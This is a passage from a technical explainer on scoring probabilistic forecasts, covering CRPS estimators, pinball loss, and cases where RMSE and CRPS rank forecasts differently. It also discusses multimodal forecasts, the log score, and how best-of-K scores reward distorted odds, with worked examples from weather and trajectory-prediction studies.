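Jordan and colleagues use an equivalent formula in their R package, scoringRules. The fair version replaces (i − ½)/M with (i − 1)/(M − 1).

### Scoring quantiles

The sorted formula is also a sum of penalties for quantile forecasts. Let q be a forecast of the quantile at level α, the value that the outcome should fall below with probability α. Its *pinball loss* is

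α(y − q) if the outcome is at or above q, and (1 − α)(q − y) if it is below.

At level 0.9, a forecast that is too low costs nine times as much per degree as one that is too high, so the best choice is a value that the outcome exceeds only 10% of the time. Matheson and Winkler used a problem of this type in 1973, the newsboy who must decide how many papers to order when unsold copies and missed sales have different costs. Integrating the loss over all levels gives another form of CRPS:

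CRPS = 2 ∫ pinball loss at level α dα, from α = 0 to α = 1.

The plain estimator treats the sorted members as quantiles at the levels (i − ½)/M and doubles the average of their pinball losses. For the four members 2, 3, 7 and 8, the levels are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The losses are 0.625, 1.5, 0 and 0.125, and twice their average is 1.125 again. The fair version uses levels that run from 0 to 1. With two members the levels are 0 and 1, so a lower member below the outcome and an upper member above it both have zero loss.

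Many time-series studies approximate the integral with a short list of quantiles. GluonTS, a widely used forecasting library, by default averages the loss over nine levels, from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. This grid leaves out the levels near 0 and 1, where the expected loss is smallest, so the average tends to be too high. For a normal forecast that matches the true distribution, it gives 0.617σ instead of 0.564σ, an error of 9%. Drawing more sample paths doesn't reduce this error, because it comes from the grid. Using 99 levels from 0.01 to 0.99 reduces it to about 1%, and using nine levels at 1/18, 3/18 and so on up to 17/18 reduces it to 0.8%.

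Because the score uses only nine quantiles, two forecasts that share them get the same score even if one has far longer tails. The nine-level score is therefore proper but not strictly proper.

When the submitted values are quantiles rather than random draws, plain CRPS is a better choice than fair CRPS. Zamo and Naveau cite a proof by Jochen Bröcker that quantiles at the levels (i − ½)/M give the lowest expected plain CRPS of any M values. For a standard normal distribution and ten values, these quantiles have an expected plain CRPS of 0.568, close to the true 0.564, whereas ten random draws would average 0.621. The fair formula gives 0.509 for the same quantiles, about 10% too low, because it corrects for random sampling error, which the quantiles don't have.

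| Submitted values | What to evaluate | Estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws | The distribution behind them | Fair |
| Random draws | The ensemble as issued | Plain |
| Quantiles at levels (i − ½)/M | The distribution behind them | Plain |

Some statistical methods can produce only a limited set of quantiles and repeat values when asked for more. When Zamo and Naveau requested 1,002 quantiles for the Canadian wind forecasts, they received only about a hundred distinct values on average. If there are fewer than about 30 distinct values, they advise against using the CRPS of individual cases and urge caution even with averages. If there are more, they recommend interpolating between the distinct values before applying the plain formula.

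### From one step to many

For a forecast with many steps, CRPS is usually computed at each step and then averaged. *Learning calibrated probabilistic forecasts using Koopman mode decomposition* (2026) averages over the components of its forecasts in this way. The average depends only on the marginal distributions, while the energy score replaces |X − y| with the distance between whole paths.

Researchers often convert the average CRPS into a *skill score*, which is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's average CRPS to that of a reference forecast. A skill score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means no improvement on the reference. If the reference is the ensemble 4, 5, 5 and 6, the ensemble 2, 3, 7 and 8 has a skill score of 1 − 1.125/1.625, or about 0.31. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, although for the Brier score the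 gain from hedging becomes negligible as the number of cases grows.

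## When do RMSE and CRPS rank forecasters the same way, and when do they disagree?

Ensemble-mean RMSE depends only on the forecast's mean, whereas CRPS also depends on its spread and shape. The two scores can disagree when one forecaster has the better mean and another describes the uncertainty better. They tend to agree when all the forecasters get the spread and shape about equally right, because the forecasters then differ mainly in the accuracy of their means. For two simple kinds of forecast, CRPS follows directly from RMSE.

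### Reliable normal forecasts

Suppose every forecast is normal and reliable, with standard deviation σ. In any one case, the expected CRPS is σ/√π and the expected squared error of the mean is σ². If a forecaster's σ were the same in every case, its average CRPS would be its ensemble-mean RMSE divided by √π, or 0.564 times the RMSE. The two scores would therefore rank all such forecasters the same way.

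In practice σ changes, since some days are easier to forecast than others. CRPS then depends on the average of σ, while RMSE depends on the average of σ². Leung and colleagues describe the variation with the quantity

h = variance of σ / (average of σ)²,

which is 0 if σ is constant. For reliable normal forecasts they derive

CRPS = member RMSE / √(2π) × 1/√(1 + h).

For ensemble-mean RMSE, √(2π) becomes √π, because the member RMSE of a reliable ensemble is √2 times as large.

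Because of the factor containing h, RMSE and CRPS can rank even two reliable forecasters in opposite orders. Suppose one forecaster always has a σ of 1. The other has a σ of 0.4 in half of the cases, where its information is very good, and 1.4 in the rest, where its information is poor. Both can be reliable for the same outcomes because they have different information.

| σ | Ensemble-mean RMSE | CRPS |
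|---|---|---|
| 1 in every case | 1.00 | 0.564 |
| 0.4 in half the cases, 1.4 in the other half | 1.03 | 0.508 |

The second forecaster is better on CRPS but worse on RMSE, because squaring the errors gives more weight to the uncertain cases, where this forecaster does badly.

Leung and colleagues tested the relation on simulated two-dimensional turbulence, using a 2048 by 2048 grid. They took a long simulation, added small random disturbances to make a "truth", and disturbed that in the same way to make four ensemble members. The truth was statistically indistinguishable from the members, so the ensemble was reliable by construction. They repeated this for 30 start dates, ran each simulation until the errors had almost stopped growing, and scored both velocity components.

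While the errors grew by several orders of magnitude, CRPS stayed within a factor of two of member RMSE divided by √(2π), with the largest gaps for the largest eddies. In a separate 48-member run from one start date, changes in σ explained most of the gap. h peaked at about 1, which lowers CRPS by 29% relative to RMSE. The forecast distributions also became visibly non-normal during the simulation, but this had little effect on the ratio of CRPS to RMSE.

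This is good evidence that the two scores grow together as forecasts lose accuracy. It is weaker evidence that they rank forecasters the same way, because a factor of two is far larger than the few percent that often separate competing systems. The test included only reliable ensembles, so it provides no evidence about unreliable ones.

### Normal forecasts with the wrong spread

The general formula from Leung and colleagues also covers unreliable normal forecasts. Let the outcome have standard deviation σ around the forecast's mean, and let the forecast's own standard deviation be rσ. If there is no bias,

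expected CRPS = σ [√(2(1 + r²)) − r] / √π.

Ensemble-mean RMSE is σ whatever the value of r, assuming a large ensemble. The table shows both for σ = 1.

| Forecast spread as a share of the correct spread (r) | Ensemble-mean RMSE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.798 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.610 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.570 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.564 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.569 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.656 |

CRPS is lowest at the correct spread but changes little near it. A spread that is 20% too small raises CRPS by only about 1%. Such a forecaster would still have a lower CRPS than a perfectly reliable one if its ensemble mean were 2% more accurate. The two scores should therefore mostly agree on the ranking of systems with roughly the right spread, and should disagree often only when a system's spread is badly wrong.

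The comparison with member RMSE is more sensitive to missing spread. Leung and colleagues calculate that each 1% of missing spread raises the ratio of CRPS to member RMSE by about 0.5%, mostly because member RMSE falls as the members move closer together.

### Forecasts with only two possible values

The second exact relation doesn't require reliability. Suppose the outcome can take only two values, a distance d apart, and every forecast puts all its probability on them. Let p be the forecast probability of the upper value, and let o be 1 if the upper value occurs and 0 otherwise.

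Between the two values, the forecast's cumulative distribution is 1 − p and the outcome's step function is 1 − o. The squared gap between them is (p − o)² over a width of d, and there is no gap anywhere else. Therefore

CRPS = d(p − o)².

The forecast's mean lies pd above the lower value, and the outcome lies od above it, so

squared error of the mean = d²(p − o)².

Dividing one by the other gives

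CRPS = squared error of the mean / d.

If d is the same in every case, the average CRPS is the average squared error divided by a constant, because both are multiples of the Brier score for the upper value. The forecaster with the lower ensemble-mean RMSE therefore has the lower CRPS on any set of cases, however poor the forecasts are.

The earlier example, in which a quantity settles at +1 or −1 after a signal that is right 80% of the time, fits these conditions with d = 2.

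| Forecast | Ensemble-mean RMSE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| The true probabilities, given the signal | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| The likelier value, with certainty | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| Even chances, ignoring the signal | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| The mean as a single value, +0.6 or −0.6 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

In the first three rows, CRPS is half the square of the RMSE, and the two rankings match. The last forecast does not meet the conditions because it puts its probability on values that never occur. It ties for first place on RMSE but comes last on CRPS, behind a forecaster who ignored the signal.

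The relation also requires d, the distance between the two possible values, to be the same in every case. CRPS multiplies each case's Brier penalty by d, and squared error multiplies it by d². If d varies, cases with a larger d count for more in the RMSE than in CRPS, much as the uncertain cases do for normal forecasts.

### A biased forecast with the better CRPS

RMSE and CRPS can rank two forecasters in opposite orders if one has a small bias and the other has no spread. Suppose the outcomes follow N(0,1). One forecaster submits the single value 0, which is the true mean. Another submits a large ensemble drawn from N(0.3,1), which has the right spread and shape but is 0.3 too high.

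| Forecast | Ensemble-mean RMSE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| The single value 0 | 1 | 0.798 |
| N(0.3,1) | 1.044 | 0.589 |
| N(0,1), the true distribution | 1 | 0.564 |

The biased ensemble has an RMSE of √(1 + 0.3²), or 1.044, which is 4.4% higher than the single value's, but its CRPS is 26% lower.

The last row shows how large each fault is on the CRPS scale. Compared with the true distribution, the bias raises CRPS by 0.025 and the missing spread raises it by 0.234, about nine times as much. Even with a bias of 0.9, the ensemble would still have the better CRPS, at 0.785, although its RMSE would be 1.35.

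Whether the biased ensemble is the better forecast depends on its use. For someone who needs one number, the single value of 0 is better. The ensemble is more useful for estimating the chance of an outcome above 2, because it gives 4.5% and the single value gives 0%, while the true chance is 2.3%.

### Recovering a hidden value

*Pointwise Metrics Mislead* (Baattrup, Jeppe and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which model rankings reverse between RMSE and CRPS. The paper studies reconstruction, which means inferring a hidden quantity from an imperfect measurement, rather than forecasting. Both scores work the same way there, with the hidden quantity in place of the future outcome.

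In the first experiment, the hidden number z is equally likely to be anywhere from −5 to 5. The models receive only its square plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Squaring removes the sign, so a measurement near 9 fits values of z near 3 and −3 equally well. The models were trained on 50,000 examples and tested on recovering z in 10,000 new ones.

An ordinary regression network, trained on squared error, gave a single value. The other three models gave distributions. The first predicted the mean and spread of a single normal distribution, and the second predicted a mixture of two normals. The third was a *normalizing flow*, a network that reshapes simple random noise into samples from a more complicated distribution. Baattrup and colleagues took 500 samples for each measurement and averaged the results over five training runs.

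| Model | RMSE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 2.877 | 2.487 |
| One normal distribution | 4.049 | 1.509 |
| Mixture of two normals | 4.062 | 1.286 |
| Normalizing flow | 4.091 | 1.285 |
| Normalizing flow, samples averaged | 2.879 | 2.486 |

Regression has by far the lowest RMSE in the first four rows and by far the highest CRPS. It learned to predict 0 every time because the positive and negative outcomes cancel out.

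The flow's RMSE of 4.091, however, is the error of a random draw, so it is effectively member RMSE. It is about √2 times the 2.879 in the last row, as expected for a reliable ensemble. Averaging the flow's samples before scoring gives its ensemble-mean RMSE, which is practically the same as the regression's. Baattrup and colleagues found the same 2.879 when they averaged the mixture's samples. The flow and the regression therefore tie on ensemble-mean RMSE, but the flow has the better CRPS. The rankings reverse in the table because it scores the flow with member RMSE, which penalises spread.

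The last row also shows that replacing the 500 samples with their mean nearly doubles CRPS, from 1.285 to 2.486, even though the trained model is the same.

The two-value relation predicts these numbers well. Without noise, the outcome would be either +|z| or −|z|, which are 2|z| apart. The mean would be 0 and its squared error z², so the CRPS of the true distribution would be z²/(2|z|), or |z|/2. The average of |z| is 2.5, which gives 1.25, slightly below the flow's score with noise. Forecasting only the value 0 would give a CRPS of |z|, or 2.5 on average, close to the regression's 2.487.

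The second experiment used about 950,000 simulated particle collisions that produce pairs of top quarks. Two neutrinos escape the detector in each collision, so several reconstructions can fit the same measurements. The table gives the scores for one angle between decay products. The distribution of this angle often has two peaks. The transformers, which are neural networks, and the analytic solver, which solves the equations of the decay, each return a single answer.

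| Model | RMSE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic solver | 1.740 | 1.036 |
| Transformer trained on squared error | 1.506 | 0.943 |
| Transformer with an added penalty on its overall distribution | 1.517 | 0.950 |
| Discrete flow | 1.780 | 0.552 |
| Continuous flow | 1.816 | 0.566 |

RMSE and CRPS rank methods the same way within each of two groups: methods that give a single answer and methods that give a distribution. The transformer trained only on squared error is the best of the three single-answer methods on both scores, and the discrete flow beats the continuous flow on both. The rankings differ only when single-answer methods are compared with methods that give a distribution.

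Baattrup and colleagues explain that a single sample from a flow falls near one peak, whereas the transformers lower their RMSE by averaging across peaks. The RMSE column therefore again compares random draws with averages. For a reliable ensemble of a quantity that doesn't wrap around, averaging the samples would reduce the discrete flow's RMSE from 1.780 to about 1.26, which would put it ahead of the transformers on RMSE too. Angles do wrap around, so that figure is only a rough guide. Each model was also trained only once, although the gaps in CRPS are large.

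### When every forecaster submits one value

For single-valued forecasts, CRPS is the absolute error, so it can rank forecasters differently from RMSE only because absolute and squared error differ. Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, constructed four forecasters that have the same information, a "weather state" that determines the skewed distribution of the outcome, and differ only in the number they report. The scores come from 10,000 simulated cases.

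| Number reported | RMSE | CRPS (absolute error) | Potential CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weather state itself | 10.00 | 6.21 | 3.52 |
| Mean of the distribution | 7.58 | 5.09 | 3.52 |
| Median | 7.75 | 5.00 | 3.52 |
| Value exceeded 10% of the time | 12.46 | 9.79 | 3.52 |

As expected, the mean has the lowest RMSE and the median the lowest CRPS. The last column is Gneiting and colleagues' measure for comparing the information in the forecasts. They convert each forecaster's values into distributions after the fact, choosing those with the lowest average CRPS, provided that a higher forecast value never leads to lower quantiles. The four reported numbers rise and fall together, so they all give the same distributions and the same score.

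They are concerned that machine-learned weather models can train on squared error, while models built on physical equations can't, which may bias an RMSE comparison in favor of the machine-learned models. On real forecasts, the machine-learned model GraphCast still beat ECMWF's high-resolution physical model on potential CRPS, so its lead doesn't depend on the choice of RMSE. Potential CRPS is somewhat optimistic because it uses the outcomes to build the distributions it scores, but its value for ECMWF's single forecast was very close to the actual CRPS of ECMWF's ensemble.

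In *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models*, Brenowitz, Cohen and colleagues (2024) built each ensemble from nine single forecasts for the same moment, started at 12-hour intervals. Some of the nine started after the nominal start time, so the method works for comparing past forecasts but not for issuing new ones.

GraphCast's single forecasts had a lower RMSE than those of Pangu-Weather, another machine-learned model, and the gap grew with lead time. Their ensembles were nearly tied on both CRPS and ensemble-mean RMSE. For the height of the 500 hPa pressure level, a standard measure of large-scale weather patterns, Pangu-Weather had the lowest CRPS at many lead times. So the two ensemble scores largely agreed with each other, and the main disagreement was with the RMSE of single forecasts. Brenowitz and colleagues used the uncorrected ensemble-mean RMSE, which they note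 favours models with too little spread when ensembles are small.

### Seven weather systems over ten days

A larger comparison, in *Proper Scoring Rule-based Diffusion for Probabilistic Weather Forecasting* (Park, Nam and colleagues, 2026), shows how often the two scores disagree. It reports CRPS and ensemble-mean RMSE for seven ensemble systems at lead times of one, three and ten days. ECMWF's ensemble, GenCast and NeuralGCM are included for reference and ran under different configurations. The other four systems are two versions each of the machine-learned models MOSAIC and U-Cast. One version of each model trains on CRPS alone, and the other also learns to recover future weather from noisy versions of it.

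Seven systems forecast the 500 hPa level, the temperature at 850 hPa and the humidity at 700 hPa at three lead times, which gives 189 pairwise comparisons. RMSE and CRPS rank the two systems in opposite order in only seven of them.

- At one day, the only change is for the 500 hPa level, where NeuralGCM and the CRPS-trained MOSAIC swap fifth and sixth place.
- At three days, the orders differ only for humidity, where NeuralGCM is sixth on CRPS and third on RMSE.
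- At ten days, one pair changes places for each of the three variables. For the 500 hPa level it is the top two, with NeuralGCM ahead on CRPS and GenCast ahead on RMSE.

The humidity forecasts at three days show the largest disagreement.

| System | CRPS | Ensemble-mean RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| MOSAIC, extra training | 0.365 | 0.800 |
| GenCast | 0.367 | 0.807 |
| MOSAIC | 0.372 | 0.814 |
| U-Cast, extra training | 0.372 | 0.814 |
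| U-Cast | 0.373 | 0.817 |
| NeuralGCM | 0.380 | 0.812 |
| ECMWF ensemble | 0.427 | 0.902 |

NeuralGCM ranks three places higher on RMSE than on CRPS, but its RMSE is within 1% of those of the three systems it passes. Every other reversed pair in the comparison is also within 1% on RMSE, so a slightly different set of test dates might have changed the order of some pairs. Among the four systems that Park and colleagues trained themselves, RMSE and CRPS disagree on only one of 54 comparisons.

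CRPS and RMSE rank the systems in almost the same order partly because the ratio of CRPS to RMSE is nearly the same for every system. At ten days, it differs by less than 3% among the seven systems for any one variable. The ratio is about 0.42 for the 500 hPa level, well below the 0.564 for reliable normal forecasts with constant spread. Spread that varies by place and day would lower the ratio in this way.

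Disagreements are easier to find when some ensembles have the wrong spread. *Diffusion Distillation for Efficient Weather Ensembles* compares several ways to compress GenCast into a faster model, using 25-member forecasts from 12 start dates. Two existing methods produced competitive ensemble means at short lead times, but their CRPS worsened faster because their members were too similar.

Millard and colleagues compared four settings of a method that creates an ensemble by disturbing the weather state. The settings control how closely the disturbed states follow the original. For temperature near the ground at 60 hours, the loosest setting ranked second on CRPS (1.80) but last on ensemble-mean RMSE (5.02). At 120 hours it ranked second on CRPS and third on RMSE. At 180 and 234 hours, both scores ranked the settings in the same order. These results come from a coarse model and a single start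 date, so they show that the two rankings can differ but not how often they do.

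## How strongly does CRPS reward a forecast with several separate peaks?

When a quantity settles at +1 or −1 with equal probability, a two-peak ensemble, an all-zero ensemble and a standard normal forecast have the same ensemble-mean RMSE but different expected CRPS.

| Forecast | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|
| Half the probability at +1, half at −1 | 0.500 |
| N(0,1) | 0.602 |
| The single value 0 | 1 |
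| The single value +1 | 1 |

The honest forecast scores best, as it must under a strictly proper rule. N(0,1) scores second best, although its peak is at 0, where the outcome never falls. Replacing the single value 0 with the honest forecast improves the score by 0.5. N(0,1) achieves about 80% of that improvement just by having the right spread, and the other 20% depends on putting the probability in the right places. The two single values tie, as they do on absolute error.

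A forecast can put all its probability on the two possible values, +1 and −1, and still do no better than N(0,1). If it gives +1 a 75% chance, its expected CRPS is 2 × (0.25² + 0.25), or 0.625.

### Peaks with some width

Suppose the quantity now ends up near +1 or near −1, with a normal error of standard deviation 0.5 around each value. The true density has two peaks, each 3.7 times as high as the trough between them. A second forecaster reports a normal curve with the right mean, 0, and variance, 1² + 0.5² = 1.25. This curve peaks at 0, where its density is 3.3 times the true density.

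The honest forecaster's expected CRPS is half the average distance between two independent outcomes. Half of the time, both outcomes come from the same peak and are 0.564 apart on average. Otherwise, they come from different peaks and are 2.001 apart on average. The overall average is 1.283, so the expected CRPS is 0.641.

The second forecaster's excess over this score is ∫ (F − G)² dz, where the true and forecast cumulative distributions are

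G(z) = ½Φ((z + 1)/0.5) + ½Φ((z − 1)/0.5) and F(z) = Φ(z/1.118).

| Threshold z | True G | Normal curve F | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.579 | 0.673 | 0.0088 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.814 | 0.0042 |
| 1.5 | 0.921 | 0.910 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.989 | 0.963 | 0.0006 |

The squared gaps are the same for negative thresholds. Their integral is 0.014, so the normal curve scores 0.655, only 2% worse than the honest forecast.

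The loss is small because CRPS compares cumulative distributions rather than densities. The normal curve puts too much probability in the trough, but only a short distance from the peaks. At most 10% of the probability is on the wrong side of any threshold, and CRPS squares this gap, so 0.1 becomes 0.01.

Other mistakes that worsen CRPS by the same amount look much less serious. A forecast with exactly the right two-peaked shape scores just as badly if it is shifted up by 0.22. A forecast with both peaks in the right place scores slightly worse than that if it gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%. Plain CRPS is also about 2% worse for a reliable 50-member ensemble because of its limited size, so 50 random draws from the correct distribution would do about as well as a normal curve scored by its exact formula.

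How much CRPS rewards separate peaks depends on how narrow they are compared with the distance between them.

| Standard deviation of each peak | Peak height relative to trough | Honest forecast | Normal curve with the same mean and variance | Extra CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No probability between the peaks | 0.500 | 0.602 | 20% |
| 0.25 | About 1,500 | 0.571 | 0.615 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 3.7 | 0.641 | 0.655 | 2% |
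| 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.718 | 0.721 | 0.5% |

The peaks in the last row are still high enough to meet the 1.18 criterion that Bertossa and colleagues used to find double peaks in temperature forecasts. In the hidden-number experiment by Baattrup and colleagues, most measurements left two narrow, widely separated possibilities, and a single normal distribution had a CRPS 17% higher than a mixture of two normals. Missing sharp peaks can therefore raise CRPS noticeably, but merging two broad peaks raises it very little.

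### When the outcome falls between the peaks

Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, makes a stronger objection: a forecast can get its best CRPS from an outcome that it treated as nearly impossible. To see why, keep the forecast fixed and move the outcome y up slightly. It moves away from all the probability below it and towards all the probability above it, while the term for the forecast's own spread stays the same. The slope of the score is therefore

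F(y) − (1 − F(y)) = 2F(y) − 1,

which is negative below the median, zero at the median and positive above it. CRPS is lowest when the outcome falls at the forecast's median, however little probability the forecast put there.

In the earlier example, the forecast with members 2, 3, 7 and 8 scores 1.125 for any outcome from 3 to 7, because every value in that range is a median of the members. This includes an outcome of 5, even though the nearest members are 2 away from it. An outcome of 8 matches one member exactly but gets a worse score, 1.625.

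Du calls a scoring rule *implausible* if a forecast can score worse than a rival even when it gives the outcome arbitrarily many times more density. To show that CRPS has this property, Du compares two forecasts with the same two-peaked shape but different centres. For example, forecast A could have peaks of width 0.5 at −1 and +1, and forecast B could have the same peaks at 0 and 2. An outcome of 0 would then fall on one of B's peaks and in the trough between A's.

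| Forecast | Density at the outcome 0 | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| A, peaks at −1 and +1 | 0.108 | 0.367 |
| B, peaks at 0 and 2 | 0.399 | 0.558 |

A has the better CRPS. Most of A's probability is about 1 away from the outcome, whereas half of B's is very close to the outcome and the other half is about 2 away.

Du then imagines a modeller whose outcomes always fall at or very near 0. The modeller's forecast has a fixed two-peaked shape, and the modeller can adjust only its centre. CRPS is lowest with the centre at 0, which puts every outcome in the trough between the peaks. With the widths used here, moving the centre to +1 or −1 would put a peak on the outcomes but raise the score from 0.367 to 0.558.

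Du's example shows that CRPS doesn't always give credit for probability near the outcome, although its supporters often say it does. CRPS does always give a better score to a forecast that has less probability than another on the wrong side of every threshold. Neither A nor B meets this condition, because each has less probability than the other on the wrong side of some thresholds.

### What propriety does and doesn't guarantee

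Defenders of CRPS usually reply that propriety concerns different forecasts under the same distribution of outcomes, whereas Du's argument compares different outcomes under the same forecast. Du acknowledges in a footnote that analysts normally vary the forecast. A forecaster can't control whether the outcome falls at the median. If A is the true distribution, outcomes near 0 are uncommon and A's average score is 0.641, not 0.367, and no other forecast has a lower average.

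If the modeller in the modelling example can report any distribution, the correct forecast is the single value 0, because every outcome is 0. Its CRPS is 0, which is lower than that of A, B and every other two-peaked forecast.

This defence fails when every available forecast is wrong, because propriety guarantees nothing about the ranking of wrong forecasts. Du's modeller can't report a single value, and developers who compare real models are in a similar position because none of their models is perfect. CRPS then favours the candidate with the smallest ∫ (F − G)², which may not be the most useful one.

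If every outcome is 0, A and B are both badly wrong, but in different ways.

| Question | True answer | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a value above 1.5 | 0% | 8% | 42% |
| Chance of a value within 0.25 of 0 | 100% | 6% | 19% |

A is better for a user who needs to know whether the value will exceed a limit, while B is better for one who wants to know which values are likely. Du's example shows that CRPS is a poor guide for the second user, which limits its usefulness to anyone who wants an ensemble to show distinct possible futures.

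### The log score

Du recommends always reporting the log score too. The log score depends only on the density at the outcome, so a forecast that gave the outcome more density always scores better. In the modelling example, the log score would favour a centre near +1 or −1 because that puts a peak on the outcomes.

With two peaks of width 0.5, the expected log score is 1.359 for the honest forecast and 1.531 for the normal curve, using natural logarithms. The difference is 0.172, so the honest forecast gives the outcomes about 19% more density, as a geometric average. This figure isn't comparable with the 2% for CRPS because the two scores use different scales. It is fairer to compare each score's penalty for missing the peaks with its penalty for a bias. Replacing the peaks with a normal curve worsens CRPS as much as a bias of 0.22 does, and worsens the log score as much as a bias of 0.35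 does. The log score therefore gives the peaks more weight, though not overwhelmingly more.

Differences in log score also stay the same when the forecast quantity changes scale, but CRPS rankings can change. Du gives an example with two forecasts of wind speed, which can be cubed to give wind power. The first forecast has the better CRPS if the observed speed is below 11.5 when scored on speed, or below about 11.9 when scored on power. Between these values, the CRPS ranking depends on which variable is scored. This is a drawback if the forecasts need one ranking for all purposes. For a user who cares about errors in power, scoring power directly makes sense.

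The log score is hard to use with an ensemble mainly because it needs a density, and an ensemble is only a list of values. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) notes that sophisticated models often have no explicit formula for their density, so forecasters must approximate it. A common method, *kernel density estimation*, centers a small normal curve on each value and averages the curves.

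This smoothing can remove the structure that the log score is supposed to detect. One rule of thumb sets the standard deviation of each small curve to 1.06 times that of the members, divided by the fifth root of M. For 50 draws from the honest two-peaked forecast, this gives about 0.54, which is wider than the peaks. On average, the smoothing widens each peak from 0.5 to 0.74 and leaves the peaks only 1.3 times as high as the trough. When both forecasts are smoothed this way, the honest forecast's lead over the normal curve falls from 0.17 to about 0.10, even before any noise from the random draws. Narrower curves would preserve the trough better but make the estimate noisier.

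The log score is also infinite if the forecast gave the outcome no probability, and one such case makes the average infinite. Du replies that forecasters should not report improbable outcomes as impossible, and can replace zeros with small probabilities. That is sound advice for a person stating beliefs, but an ensemble gives zero density to any value between its members until someone chooses how to smooth it. The penalty may therefore reflect the smoothing as much as the forecast.

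Koki, Meligkotsidou and Vrontos (2018), in *Forecasting under model uncertainty*, reach the opposite conclusion from Du. Their model of financial volatility switches between two hidden states. Because its forecasts have several peaks, they prefer CRPS, which takes distance into account, and they object to the log score's harsh penalties for low-probability events. They disagree with Du about near misses. CRPS is the better choice if an outcome just outside a peak should count as nearly right. If the user cares whether values in the trough are as unlikely as forecast, the log score tests this more directly.

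The log score and CRPS also treat other errors differently. Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, shows that the log score favours errors on the side of caution. If the true probability of an event is 90%, forecasts of 85% and 95% have the same expected Brier score, but the 85% forecast has the better expected log score (0.336 against 0.346, where lower is better). CRPS likewise gives the same expected score to two forecasts whose cumulative distributions miss the truth by equal amounts in opposite directions. Du compares forecasts with too much and too little spread. When outcomes follow N(0,1), the log score ranks a normal forecast with double the correct standard deviation above one with half of it. CRPS ranks the narrower forecast higher, with an expected score of 0.610 against 0.656 for the wider one.

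To score a whole path, the log score needs a density with one dimension for each value in the path. In *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction*, Thiede and Brahma (2019) consider this density infeasible to estimate from samples unless the path is very short. Researchers who predict the movement of people and vehicles have mostly used a simpler kind of score.

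### Scoring only the closest path

A *best-of-K score* measures only the error of the sampled path, out of K, that came closest to the realised path. In motion prediction, the usual version is the *minimum average displacement error*, or minADE. It averages the distance between the predicted and actual positions over all time steps for each sampled path, then takes the smallest of the K averages. A variant called minFDE uses only the final position.

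*FlowATC* (2026), which predicts aircraft paths, explains the appeal of best-of-K scores. An aircraft may turn left, turn right, continue or enter a holding pattern, and its earlier positions may not reveal which. Scoring every sample, as member RMSE does, would penalise a model for covering all of these possibilities. A best-of-K score instead rewards a model if at least one sample is close to the actual path. *FlowATC* reports scores for K = 1, 5 and 20 to show how quickly extra samples improve coverage.

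The drawback is that the other samples don't affect the score. In the +1/−1 example, any set of ten paths that includes both values scores a perfect 0, whether five or nine of them are at +1.

The score also encourages forecasters to report the wrong odds. Let p be the true probability of +1, and suppose that a forecaster draws K independent samples from a distribution that gives +1 a probability of q. The error is 0 if any sample matches the outcome and 2 if none does. All the samples miss with probability (1 − q)^K if the outcome is +1 and q^K if it is −1, so the expected error is

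2[p(1 − q)^K + (1 − p)q^K].

At the minimum, the slope with respect to q is zero, which requires

(1 − p)q^(K−1) = p(1 − q)^(K−1).

Rearranging gives the best odds to report:

q/(1 − q) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/(K−1)).

They are the true odds to the power 1/(K − 1). The table shows the effect when the true probability of +1 is 90%.

| Number of samples K | Best probability to report for +1 | Expected error if honest | Expected error if reporting 50% |
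|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 90% | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 61% | 0.106 | 0.031 |
| 20 | 53% | 0.024 | 0.000002 |

With one sample, the formula doesn't apply and the best choice is always the more likely value. With two samples and two possible outcomes, it is best to sample honestly, from the true probabilities. With more samples, the forecaster does better by sampling at odds closer to even than the true ones. Six honest samples all land on +1 more than half of the time, which leaves −1 uncovered, and the extra copies of +1 don't improve the score. A forecaster who ignores the available information and samples at even odds therefore has less than a third of the honest forecaster's error at K = 6.

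Reporting results for several values of K doesn't solve the problem. If the true probability is 90%, the forecasts that score best at the three values of K in *FlowATC* would be 100%, 63% and 53%.

### Too much spread

Thiede and Brahma derive a similar result for continuous quantities. Suppose a forecaster draws N samples from a density P, while the true density is Q. In one dimension and with many samples, the distance from an outcome at x to the nearest sample is roughly proportional to 1/(N·P(x)). The expected error is therefore proportional to

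∫ Q(x)/P(x) dx,

and the density P that minimises it is proportional to √Q. For a normal distribution, taking the square root of the density makes the standard deviation 41% larger. For two well-separated peaks of equal width with probabilities of 90% and 10%, the best report would be 75% and 25%. This is less extreme than the result for two exact values, because here extra samples in the likelier peak still reduce the distance to the outcome.

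They checked this with 50,000 outcomes from N(0,1). They raised the normal density to various powers, drew 256 samples from each resulting distribution and averaged the best-of-256 error over 100 repeats. The error was lowest at a power of 0.5, as predicted. Their proof covers only one dimension. In higher dimensions, the distance to the nearest sample shrinks more slowly as samples are added, so the best power may not be 0.5. In a ten-dimensional simulation, though, the best power was already close to 0.5 with small numbers of samples.

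Trained models show the same effect. Thiede and Brahma trained a network on 45 minutes of traffic on a US highway, using the error of the best of 100 samples as the loss. They then raised the network's estimated density at each time step to a power chosen to fit the real trajectories. The best single power for all three time steps was 2.00, which exactly undoes a square root, whereas a power of 1 would have meant that no correction was needed. On separate test data, this kind of correction improved the average log likelihood at every step, for example from −5.50 to −5.12 at the last one.

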